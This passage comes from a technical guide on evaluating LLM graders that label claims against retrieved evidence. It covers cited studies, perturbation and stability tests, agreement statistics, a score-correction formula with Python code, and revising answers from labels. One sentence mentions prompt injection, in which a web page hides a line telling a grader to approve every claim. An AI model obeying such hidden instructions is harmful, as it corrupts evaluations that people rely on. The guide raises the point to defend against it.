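A grader that always follows its bundle will repeat the bundle's errors. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), Sun, Shang and colleagues tested how models respond to false and accurate evidence. Seven models first judged claims repeatedly without evidence. A model then received false evidence, written by GPT-4o, if it had been right about a claim, and accurate evidence if it had been wrong. The table covers only claims on which the model had given the same verdict every time. It leaves out Mistral 7B, which was that consistent on only 6% of claims.

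| Model | Kept a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

High numbers in both columns are good for a fact-checker, but a high number in the first column is a fault in a grader that labels support, because it should label even a true claim CONTRADICTED if the bundle contradicts it. The second column should be close to 100% for either job, and no model reached half of that. These are mostly older models, and the scoring rewarded labels that matched the truth, so we can't tell from these figures how the same models would behave if strictly told to use only the evidence.

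A grader may also reject accurate evidence about events that happened after its training. Llama 3 8B accepted such evidence in 95% of the cases where it had been consistently wrong, but Phi-4 did so in only 24%. A grader like Phi-4 would be a poor choice for checking news.

Trusting the evidence too much is also risky. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models relied too heavily on false legal sources that looked authoritative, and larger models seemed more susceptible. Sun, Bai and Dredze add that a model that blindly follows its context may also obey instructions hidden there, such as a line in a web page telling it to approve every claim.

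To keep support and truth separate, the grader labels each claim from the retrieved evidence alone, and a second call judges the same claims without that evidence. If the two verdicts differ, someone should check the source passage and its date. The second verdict shouldn't change the label, because the graders that Kumar and colleagues tested without the source were only slightly better than chance.

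### Altering a fact in the evidence

The swapped-reference experiment can be turned into a test of any grader. In the Marie Curie example, sentence 3.1 dates the chemistry prize to 1911. The tester makes a second copy of the bundle in which that date is 1921, then has the grader label two claims against each copy:

| Evidence | Claim: she won the chemistry prize in 1911 | Claim: she won the chemistry prize in 1921 |
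|---|---|---|
| Original (1911) | SUPPORTED | CONTRADICTED |
| Altered (1921) | CONTRADICTED | SUPPORTED |

A grader working from memory gives the same labels in both rows. With the altered bundle, rejecting 1921 is a false alarm and accepting 1911 is a miss. Counting the two errors separately is useful because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model failed in opposite ways.

A few details decide whether the test means anything:

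- The change has to reach every passage. If another sentence says that Curie won the chemistry prize eight years after her 1903 prize, the altered bundle contradicts itself, and EVIDENCE_INSUFFICIENT would be a reasonable label.
- The grader has to know the original fact. Asking it the question without any evidence will establish this. A test made up of obscure facts creates no conflict, so any grader could pass it.
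- Most changes should be plausible, like the errors and outdated figures in real sources. A few absurd ones are useful as a harder test.
- The original bundle provides the baseline. If a grader mislabels 5% of claims with the original and 20% with the altered copy, the conflict accounts for about 15 points.

Altering a fact in the passage takes more work than deleting the deciding sentence, but it is a better test of whether the grader uses the passage, because the label has to change to a specific new one.

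### Repeating and rewording the prompt

Some labels change when a model grades the same input again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two answers to each of 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison. Both runs used a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between a win, a tie and a loss.

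The overall score barely moved because the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts shifted towards one model and 49 towards the other. Similarly, two runs could each count twelve false positives without flagging the same twelve. Close calls changed more often. Of the prompts that had been exact ties, 43.4% changed, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

Choosing between two answers leaves more room for doubt than labelling a fact. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 graders whether 250 statements were factually correct, without supplying evidence. Each grader received the same prompt twice and a reworded version. In one pair, the two wordings began "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The table shows how often a grader gave the same verdict both times.

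| Grader | Same prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% |

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points more than repetition alone did. When the graders instead rated summaries from 1 to 5, the figure was 18.1 points, which is a reason to prefer a few well-defined labels to a scale.

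Llama 3 8B's results show why a temperature of zero isn't enough. At that setting, a model always takes the most probable next word. Suppose it gives SUPPORTED a probability of 51% and CONTRADICTED 49%. It will answer SUPPORTED nearly every time, so the label looks stable. But rewording the prompt may shift the probabilities to 48% and 52%, and the model will then answer CONTRADICTED just as reliably. Zero temperature removes the random choice between the labels, so it can hide how close their probabilities are. It doesn't guarantee identical output from a hosted model either, as Yorke's reruns show.

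*Jagged Judges* (2026) offers a ready-made test. It repeats each item ten times at temperature zero, runs it ten more times with a random string of characters in the prompt, and presents the two opposing arguments in both orders. For leading models, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed under the repeats and random strings. For claim labels, the procedure could be:

1. Grade a sample of claims several times with the same prompt, and record how often each label changes.
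2. Grade them again with two or three reworded prompts. The label definitions must keep their meaning, because replacing "clearly implies" with "is consistent with" asks a different question.
3. Shuffle the passages and the claims, keeping a record of the original numbers so that the citations can be matched.
4. Subtract the rate of change under repetition from the rates under rewording and shuffling.

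If 2% of labels change on repetition and 7% on rewording, the wording accounts for about 5 percentage points. The results should list the claims whose labels changed, since those are probably the close calls. Each prompt needs its own repeats because stability varies between prompts. In Yorke's experiment, outcomes changed on 17.7% to 21.2% of reruns when prompts asked for reasoning, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when they asked only for a verdict. The verdict-only prompts also produced more than twice as many ties, so their consistency doesn't make them more accurate.

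### Stable labels that are wrong

A grader that called every claim SUPPORTED would pass all these tests of stability, and real graders can also be stable but biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders that chose between two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but the share of wins they gave to the answer in first position differed from an even split by 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points respectively. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was only 0.2 points. Swapping the answers revealed this bias, which repeating the comparison in the same order would have missed.

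Graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examines how far to trust a panel's verdict on a single item. On HaluEval, the majority of six graders was wrong 19.4% of the time. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the majority of a 17-model panel was wrong 34.3% of the time. One of the wrong verdicts was unanimous, but the graders' preferences for that item were unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

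They therefore combined three measures into a risk score that needs no correct labels: the panel's uncertainty, how much each grader differed from the others, and the effect of changing the order or instructions. In the half of the chatbot comparisons with the lowest risk, the error rate fell to 19.5%. With the panel's average uncertainty alone, it fell to 22.9%, so the simpler measure provided most of the benefit.

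### Tone, length and apparent authority

A claim can also sound more reliable than it is. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests graders with pairs of answers in which the correct one is plainly worded and the wrong one is embellished. One wrong answer cites a made-up 2021 paper to support the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. Another calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.

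Recent measurements suggest that such features don't always favour the wrong answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added citations or an emotional tone to either the better or the worse of two answers, using graders from 2024 and 2026. Citations changed more verdicts when added to the better answer. An emotional tone changed many verdicts when added to the better answer and almost none when added to the worse one. The graders seem to have marked good answers down for the additions more than they marked bad answers up, which would produce false alarms.

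Ordinary citations can still help an answer win. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), more varied citations raised an answer's win rate with four graders by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The graders couldn't open the cited works, so they were rewarding the appearance of support. People also preferred answers with more varied citations, but less strongly.

Studies from 2023 reported that length had large effects on graders' verdicts, but Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 graders. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons from the same benchmark, and that the graders agreed with people on about 80% to 85% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Graders that agree with people this often would normally show some correlation with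 length, so the new figure is surprisingly low. It's probably safest to treat the problem as smaller than it was, but not as solved.

A single claim can still contain confident wording or an invented source. To check whether these affect the grader's verdict, a tester can add "without doubt" or a made-up reference to claims that the bundle doesn't support. None of them should become SUPPORTED. For supported claims, the tester should change only the tone, because an added reference is a new assertion, and the grader would be right to reject it if the bundle doesn't mention it.

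Reading the grader's explanations is a poor substitute for this test. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers with an origin, date or author and found that graders often changed their verdicts without mentioning the labels. The effect was moderate when the answers were factual explanations and larger when they were creative writing.

### Leniency towards wrong answers

Earlier research cited by Feng and colleagues suggests that graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Small models show a similar tendency. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting wrong answers accounted for about 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small graders. That share also depends on how many wrong answers the test contained, so it isn't the rate at which the graders accept wrong answers.

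A checklist doesn't remove the problem completely. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) used 210 constructed answers to science questions, each with a list of ten required points. Many of the missing points had been replaced by a sentence about something closely related. On average, the grader credited 0.46 points too many per answer. This matters especially for omissions, because a false PRESENT verdict hides a false negative.

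Near misses like these are the best way to test whether a grader is too lenient. Gharsallah and colleagues made theirs by changing individual facts in correct answers. An evaluator can do the same with single claims, changing one date, name or quantity in each supported claim and counting how often the grader still accepts it. Including an equal number of unchanged claims, some of them paraphrased, will show whether a grader that catches the changes is just rejecting too many claims. That can happen when the grader has an official answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal questions, the grader wrongly rejected answers far more often than it wrongly accepted them.

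## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the scores

Planted errors and repeated runs can expose a bad grader, but people have to label a sample of the answers it will be used on to find out how often it mislabels them. Comparing their labels with the grader's gives its error rates, which an evaluator can use to correct its scores.

### Labelling a sample

1. Settle the grading prompt, then draw answers at random from the material to be graded. Leave out any answers that helped to tune the prompt.
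2. Give two people the claims, the evidence bundle and the label definitions, but not the grader's labels, which could sway them.
3. For omissions, have them list the required facts from the question and the evidence before they read the answer. They then mark each fact as present or absent.
4. Record how often the two people agree, then have them settle their differences.
5. Cross-tabulate their labels with the grader's, using one table for claims and another for required facts.
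6. Report misses and false alarms separately for each table.

In the claims table, misses and false alarms concern false positive (FP) labels. In the facts table, a miss is an absent fact that the grader marked PRESENT or never listed, and a false alarm is a false negative (FN) label on a fact the answer contains. Combining the tables would hide the grader's weaker results on omissions.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a reporting standard for scores from LLM judges. The standard covers the direction of the bias, the reliability of the human labels, a final test on data that played no part in choosing the setup, and uncertainty estimates that treat related items as a cluster. Claims from one answer are related because a grader that misreads a passage may mislabel several of them. Suppose a sample has 50 answers with ten claims each, and errors within an answer have a correlation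 of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, the ten claims from one answer carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent claims. The 500 claims are then equivalent to about 180 independent ones, so it is better to sample more answers and fewer claims from each.

When unsupported claims are rare, a random sample may contain too few of them to measure the miss rate. An evaluator can label a larger share of the claims the grader flagged, but then has to weight the results. Suppose the grader flags 200 of 2,000 claims, and people label 100 of the flagged claims and 100 of the accepted ones. Each labeled flagged claim then represents two flagged claims, and each labeled accepted claim represents 18 accepted ones.

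| | In the sample | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and unsupported | 70 | 140 |
| Flagged but supported (false alarms) | 30 | 60 |
| Accepted but unsupported (misses) | 5 | 90 |
| Accepted and supported | 95 | 1,710 |

The weighted miss rate is 90 / 230, or 39%, and the weighted false-alarm rate is 60 / 1,770, or 3.4%. Without weights, the same labels would give 7% and 24%, and the grader would appear to raise too many false alarms when its main problem is a high miss rate.

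### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of items on which the grader and the people gave the same label. It can be high for a useless grader if most claims are correct. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier to compare importance grades, adjusts for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often the two sides would agree if each handed out its labels at random in its usual proportions.

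Results on RAGTruth show the difference. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a checker that combines readings from three models. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells the checker. People had labelled 15,102 of the 16,371 RAGTruth claims as supported. The table compares the checker with a hypothetical grader that accepts every claim. The agreement and kappa figures are calculated from the published error rates.

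| | Accepts everything | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 100% | 84.9% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 0% | 90.8% |
| Raw agreement | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.43 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87.8% |

The grader that never finds an error scores seven points higher than GauntletScore on raw agreement. Kappa ranks the two correctly, but it also depends on the proportion of claims that are supported. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, GauntletScore's kappa would be 0.76 at the same error rates. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and the two error rates should always be reported with them.

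A single agreement figure also doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) had other models redo about 1,190 verdicts by Gemini 3.1 Pro on whether answers had applied a given constraint. GPT-5 changed 129 fails to passes and 20 passes to fails, so it was a more lenient grader than Gemini.

### An example from fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law*, the test on legal questions mentioned earlier, used real questions about South Korean fire-safety rules. GPT-4o graded its own answers by comparing them with the official replies of the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers then rated answers independently, with a kappa of 0.88 between them. The results, as shares of all answers, were:

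| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Raw agreement is 88.3%, and kappa is 0.74. The grader rejects correct answers much more often than it accepts wrong ones. It accepted 85% of the correct answers (61.2 / 72.0) and rejected 96.8% of the wrong ones (27.1 / 28.0), so its false-alarm rate is 15% and its miss rate is 3.2%. It therefore marks only 62.1% of the answers as correct, almost ten points below the human figure of 72.0%.

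Most false alarms occurred when the official reply was brief and GPT-4o's answer gave more detail. The few misses included generic answers that left out necessary information, such as the Ministry of National Defense. The human raters had the relevant legal texts and the grader did not, so some of the 10.8% probably reflects missing evidence rather than poor judgement.

### Correcting the observed rate

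In this kind of test, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts is its sensitivity, and the share of wrong answers that it rejects is its specificity. (Studies that treat an error as the "positive" swap the two names.) The answers that a grader accepts are a mixture of correct ones and misses:

```
observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)
```

Solving for the true rate gives

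```
true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the fire-safety grader scores a new system at 50%, the corrected rate is (0.50 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.818, or about 57%.

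The direction of the bias depends on how good the system is. A poor system produces many wrong answers for the grader to accept by mistake, while a good one produces many correct answers for it to reject. The two effects cancel when the true rate is

```
(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)
```

The fire-safety grader's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out when a system's true accuracy is about 18%. The grader understates accuracy above that point, which includes nearly every system worth using. For a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the errors cancel out at 75%, and it overstates the accuracy of every system below that.

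Grading errors also shrink the differences between systems, in this case to 82% of their true size. The grader scored GPT-4o at 24.5% without documents, 44.0% with retrieved documents and 59.0% with the right documents. Correcting for the errors raises these scores to 26.0%, 49.9% and 68.2%, so the benefit of having the right documents grows from about 34 points to 42. The correction assumes that the grader's error rates were the same in all three conditions, which the study didn't test.

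The formula works for claims too. It uses the rates from the claims table to correct precision and those from the facts table to correct recall. With more than two labels, the two rates are replaced by a table of how often the grader assigns each label to items of each true label. In a six-label simulation by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a biased grader put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that held 250, and the correction brought the average estimate to 265. Each label needs enough human-labelled examples, so rare labels may need merging.

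None of this repairs individual labels. The correction can show that about 15% of the correct answers were rejected, but not which ones.

### How certain the corrected score is

The error rates are estimates from a limited sample, so the corrected score is uncertain too. The following Python function computes the score with the 95% interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend. It adds a small amount to each count, which makes the interval more reliable when samples are small.

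```
from math import sqrt

def corrected_rate(accepted, n, right_accepted, right,
                   wrong_rejected, wrong, z=1.96):
    def correct(p, sens, spec):
        return (p + spec - 1) / (sens + spec - 1)

    estimate = correct(accepted / n, right_accepted / right,
                       wrong_rejected / wrong)

    p = (accepted + z**2 / 2) / (n + z**2)
    sens = (right_accepted + 1) / (right + 2)
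    spec = (wrong_rejected + 1) / (wrong + 2)
    t = correct(p, sens, spec)
    v_sens = sens * (1 - sens) / (right + 2)
    v_spec = spec * (1 - spec) / (wrong + 2)
    centre = t + 2 * z**2 * (t * v_sens - (1 - t) * v_spec)
    margin = z * sqrt(p * (1 - p) / (n + z**2)
                      + (1 - t)**2 * v_spec
                      + t**2 * v_sens) / (sens + spec - 1)
    return estimate, max(0, centre - margin), min(1, centre + margin)
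```

*Beyond Case Law* doesn't give the size of its human-labelled sample. Suppose the sample had 200 answers, and the grader accepted 122 of the 144 correct ones and rejected 54 of the 56 wrong ones. Suppose it then accepts 500 of 1,000 answers from the new system. The function returns a corrected estimate of 57%, with an interval from 50% to 63%. Ignoring the grader's errors would give an interval from 47% to 53%, which is narrower but doesn't contain 57%.

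With 100 human-labelled answers, the margin of error would be about 9 points on either side. It would fall to 6.6 points with 200, 4.9 with 500 and 4.4 with 1,000. Beyond that, more human labels would narrow it very little unless the grader also scored more answers from the new system.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues checked the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations, each with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human-labelled ones. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. But the corrected intervals can be wide. They were 18 to 27 percentage points wide when GPT-4.1 mini judged which of two chatbots people would prefer.

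Extra labels on correct answers narrow the interval most when the grader accepts most answers or makes most of its mistakes on correct ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the grader's error rates on them to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two groups.

An evaluator could skip the grader and have people label 200 answers from the new system, which in the example would give a margin of about 7 points, almost the same as the corrected score. The formulas of Lee, Zeng and colleagues imply that, if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat direct labelling, even with unlimited graded answers. If both are 90%, the correction is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences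 was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction saves the most labelling when one labelled sample is used for many systems, which is safe only if the grader's error rates are the same across them.

### When the correction fails

The formula still works if the new system is better or worse than the one in the labelled sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the labelled sample from 25% to 75% while keeping the test data at 50%, and the corrected score remained unbiased. A simpler method, which adds the gap between human and grader scores to the new score, became biased. In the fire-safety example that gap is 9.9 points, so the simpler method would correct 50% to 59.9%, while the formula gives 57%.

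The grader's error rates on correct and wrong answers have to stay the same, and they may not if the new system writes differently. The fire-safety grader tended to reject correct answers that were more detailed than the official reply. An observed score of 50% would mean a true score of 65% if a more talkative system raised the grader's false-alarm rate from 15% to 25%, but 51% if a terser system lowered it to 5%. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, so its error rates might also change when it grades another model's.

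Correcting a score with error rates from another dataset can make it less accurate. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore accepts 84.9% of supported claims and catches 90.8% of unsupported ones. On AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, it accepts 95.0% of supported claims and catches 57.9% of unsupported ones. Overall, it accepts about 89.6% of the news claims and people accept 89.8%, so the raw score happens to be almost exactly right. Correcting it with the RAGTruth rates gives 106%.

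The grader's error rates can also differ between systems on a single dataset. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found cases where a judge's raw scores put chatbots in the wrong order, and correcting the scores with error rates estimated for each chatbot improved the ranking. This suggests that the judge's error rates differed between chatbots. If they were the same for every chatbot, a higher raw score would always give a higher corrected score, and the correction would never change the ranking.

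The safest remedy is to label some answers from each new system and compare the grader's error rates across systems. A small sample will reveal only large changes. With 50 correct answers, for example, an evaluator can estimate a false-alarm rate of 15% only to within about 10 points. If the rates change because of a known factor, such as answer length, the evaluator can estimate them separately for short and long answers, correct each group's score and combine the results.

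The correction also becomes unreliable when a grader barely distinguishes good items from bad. One of the omission graders described earlier flagged 9.6% of the incomplete notes and 8.9% of the clean ones. The formula divides by the difference between these rates, 0.007, so it magnifies any sampling error more than 140-fold.

### How accuracy varies by task

Graders do best on short answers that they can compare with a reference. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade one-sentence answers to factual questions and checked 50 answers per model for each type of question. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked models for facts one at a time and then for five facts in one longer answer, and graded each fact separately.

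Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, graded conversational answers to trivia, medical and conspiracy questions. Two of the three researchers rated a sample of 235 answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared a grader's judgments with those of two graduate students on 200 single claims from the FActScore data.

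| Material | Grader | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers, one right answer (Goloburda and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 98.0% | One annotator |
| One-sentence answers, several right answers (Goloburda and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 99.3% | One annotator |
| Five facts in a longer answer (Obaid ul Islam and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.8% | One annotator |
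| The same facts in separate answers (Obaid ul Islam and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | One annotator |
| Conversational answers (Ibrahim and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 90.2% and 86.0% | 95.7% |
| Fire-safety law (*Beyond Case Law*) | GPT-4o | 88.3% | Kappa of 0.88 |
| Single claims (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*) | GPT-5 nano | 76.5% and 77.0% | 73.0% |

The table ranks the tasks only roughly, because the graders and the share of correct answers both vary. Answer length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since Gemini agreed with the annotator slightly more often on the longer answers, where it had a list of facts to check.

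Goloburda and colleagues also report 100% agreement on whether a model had asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. But the five models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, and three never did, so a grader that labeled every case "no" would have scored almost as well.

High agreement between two graders is not evidence of accuracy. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same label to 98.2% of 4,160 short answers. This shows only that the choice between those two graders has little effect on the labels for such answers.

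Checking claims against documents is harder. In mid-November 2026, the best average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was about 79.5%, reached by GauntletScore (79.51%) and nimble-v4-max (79.45%). Nimble-v4-max is a 27-billion-parameter model that answers closed questions with a probability. Hobbs and Hinson put the 95% interval for their own score at 78.5% to 80.5%. The top five systems that were already on the leaderboard are within one point of each other, so their order means little.

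Results on the 11 datasets behind the average are much further apart:

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL (steps in models' reasoning) | 96.0% | 85.3% | 90.6% |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 89.9% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia citations) | 71.2% | 92.7% | 81.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 95.0% | 57.9% | 76.5% |
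| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 60.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |

These are GauntletScore's figures, but the six best systems on the leaderboard also scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA. Specialised material is evidently difficult for all of them, although disputed labels could also lower the scores. Source length had a smaller effect, with GauntletScore averaging 81.0% on documents under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more.

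Graders with similar average scores can also make different errors. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one of the three models inside GauntletScore scored 79.6% alone and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The single model caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and the full system 77.5%, but the single model also rejected 20.3% of supported claims, compared with 17.5% for the full system. The full system is less likely to reject a claim because it counts evidence against the claim only when two models agree on it.

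AI laboratories now report factual error rates so low that a few false alarms can account for most of the total. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5 in its thinking mode were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. Suppose a grader catches 80% of incorrect claims. If it also flags 1% of correct claims, an observed rate of 4.5% implies a true rate of 4.4%. If it flags 4% of correct claims, the true rate is only 0.7%. The same change would lower o3's true rate from 14.8% to 11.4%, a much smaller proportional drop. A low error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the grader's false-alarm rate on the same kind of material.

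### Errors in the human labels

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but some are wrong. The two students who labelled the 200 claims agreed on only 73.0% of them. If they made errors independently and equally often, each was right about 84% of the time, and a perfect grader would have agreed with each of them on just 84% of the claims. On the same assumption, GPT-5 nano was right about 89% of the time, although it matched the students on 77%. The assumption is generous, because confusing claims often lead different people to make the same error.

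Rare human errors can distort the grader's measured miss rate when most claims are supported. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and human reviewers find all 50 but also wrongly mark 2% of the other 950, or 19 claims, as unsupported. A perfect grader would accept those 19 and appear to miss 28% of the unsupported claims (19 of 69).

Asking people whether the sources support a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, should reduce such errors. *WebGPT* (2021) used this kind of judgment to evaluate an early system that answered questions by browsing the web. It argues that whether a claim is true can be a technical, subjective or vague question, while clear rules for judging support are easier to write and help people agree.

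Rechecking disagreements can also correct some labels. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reread cases where its two graders differed and usually sided with Gemini, although it had refined its prompt on Gemini, which sometimes drew on outside knowledge. When the disagreement is between the grader and a person, the reviewer shouldn't know which label came from the grader. The review should also include some items on which the two agreed, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the grader's measured accuracy but never lower it.

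## Using the labels to revise, withhold or escalate an answer

Once a system acts on the labels, the grader's two kinds of error have different consequences. If the grader flags a correct statement as wrong, the system may delete or rewrite it, and the reader never learns that it was there. A wrong statement that the grader misses reaches the reader, who may trust it more because the answer has passed a check.

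A large share of the flags can be false alarms. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims that an automatic checker had compared with web search results. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If a system deleted every rejected claim, about a third of its deletions would be supported statements.

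Whether deletion is still worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If q is the share of flags that are right, deleting flagged claims pays when

```
q × cost of leaving an error in > (1 − q) × cost of losing a correct statement
```

If 65% of the statements labelled false positive are actually wrong, removing them is worthwhile when an error is more than about half as harmful as the loss of a correct statement. If only 20% are wrong, an error has to be more than four times as harmful, which may be true of a drug dose but probably not of a background detail.

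### Revising the answer

Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own text using a grader's reports. Their main test used IFEval, whose prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 responses, with 1,664 requirements in total, and revised each response once. Llama also revised short factual answers from HaluEval and solutions to school mathematics problems. A program scored every revision, so the scores did not depend on a grader's opinion.

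Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reports, either with or without the material it needed for grading. Without that material, it received only the response for IFEval, the question and answer but not the source for HaluEval, and the solution but not the problem for mathematics.

| What the writing model received | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | Mathematics solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
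| Nothing (before revision) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a grader without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from a grader with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The checking program's own verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the program's verdict was an exact list of the unmet requirements. With the uninformed reports, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With the bare request, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken requirements, the grader had wrongly flagged 185, and the models broke the other 146 while editing something else.

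Repeating the process on 300 of the responses lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68% over three rounds. Acting only on the most severe problem the grader flagged made the drop about 60% smaller.

A grader would normally see the user's request, so Kumar and colleagues also tried hiding only the requirements, as if they were in separate system instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

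The HaluEval test is the closest to grading against retrieved evidence, but its results are less clear. The uninformed reports did about as much harm as the bare request, so revision itself may have caused most of the loss. Gemini's gain with the source was within the margin of error. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reports with the source in view, accuracy rose by 15.7 points. This was a larger gain than the program's verdict produced, because on these questions the program reported only that an answer was wrong, without identifying the error. A grader therefore needs the source to give useful feedback, but can still write poor reports with it.

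In mathematics, the bare request for a revision led Llama to change 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work against an instruction by rereading it, but that it has nothing further to consult when checking a finished calculation. A system should therefore ask for a revision only when it can name a specific fault.

*RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) describes a more selective procedure, Retrieval Augmented Correction. If the model wrote its answer from retrieved passages, the system splits the answer into claims and uses the same passages to label each one true, false or not mentioned. It corrects only the false claims, then revises the answer to match. It keeps claims that the passages don't mention, because removing them gave worse results in preliminary tests.

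Correction produced large gains when the models first answered without passages. The factual score for biographies rose from 78.9% to 88.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 51.1% to 82.6% for Llama 3 8B. When the models had the passages from the start, correction added only 0.2 to 1.3 points for the five models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 93.4% with passages and no correction, so giving it the evidence before it wrote worked better than correcting it afterwards.

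Careless correction can also undo the benefit of retrieval. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2% on one measure when given retrieved passages. Three earlier correction methods, including CRITIC, lowered this to between 55.7% and 63.3%, while Retrieval Augmented Correction raised it to 70.4%. On biographies, Retrieval Augmented Correction took 3.9 times as long as no correction and used three times as many tokens. The models are old, and current ones may make fewer mistakes when revising.

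Both sets of results favour small edits based on specific labels. For the labels used in the grading prompts, the actions could be:

| Label | Action |
|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | Leave the wording alone |
| CONTRADICTED | Correct the claim from the quoted sentence |
| NOT_IN_EVIDENCE | Search again; if nothing turns up, remove the claim or mark it as unverified |
| EVIDENCE_INSUFFICIENT | Find the complete passage, or tell the reader that the sources disagree |
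| ABSENT (a required fact) | Add the fact from its quoted sentence |

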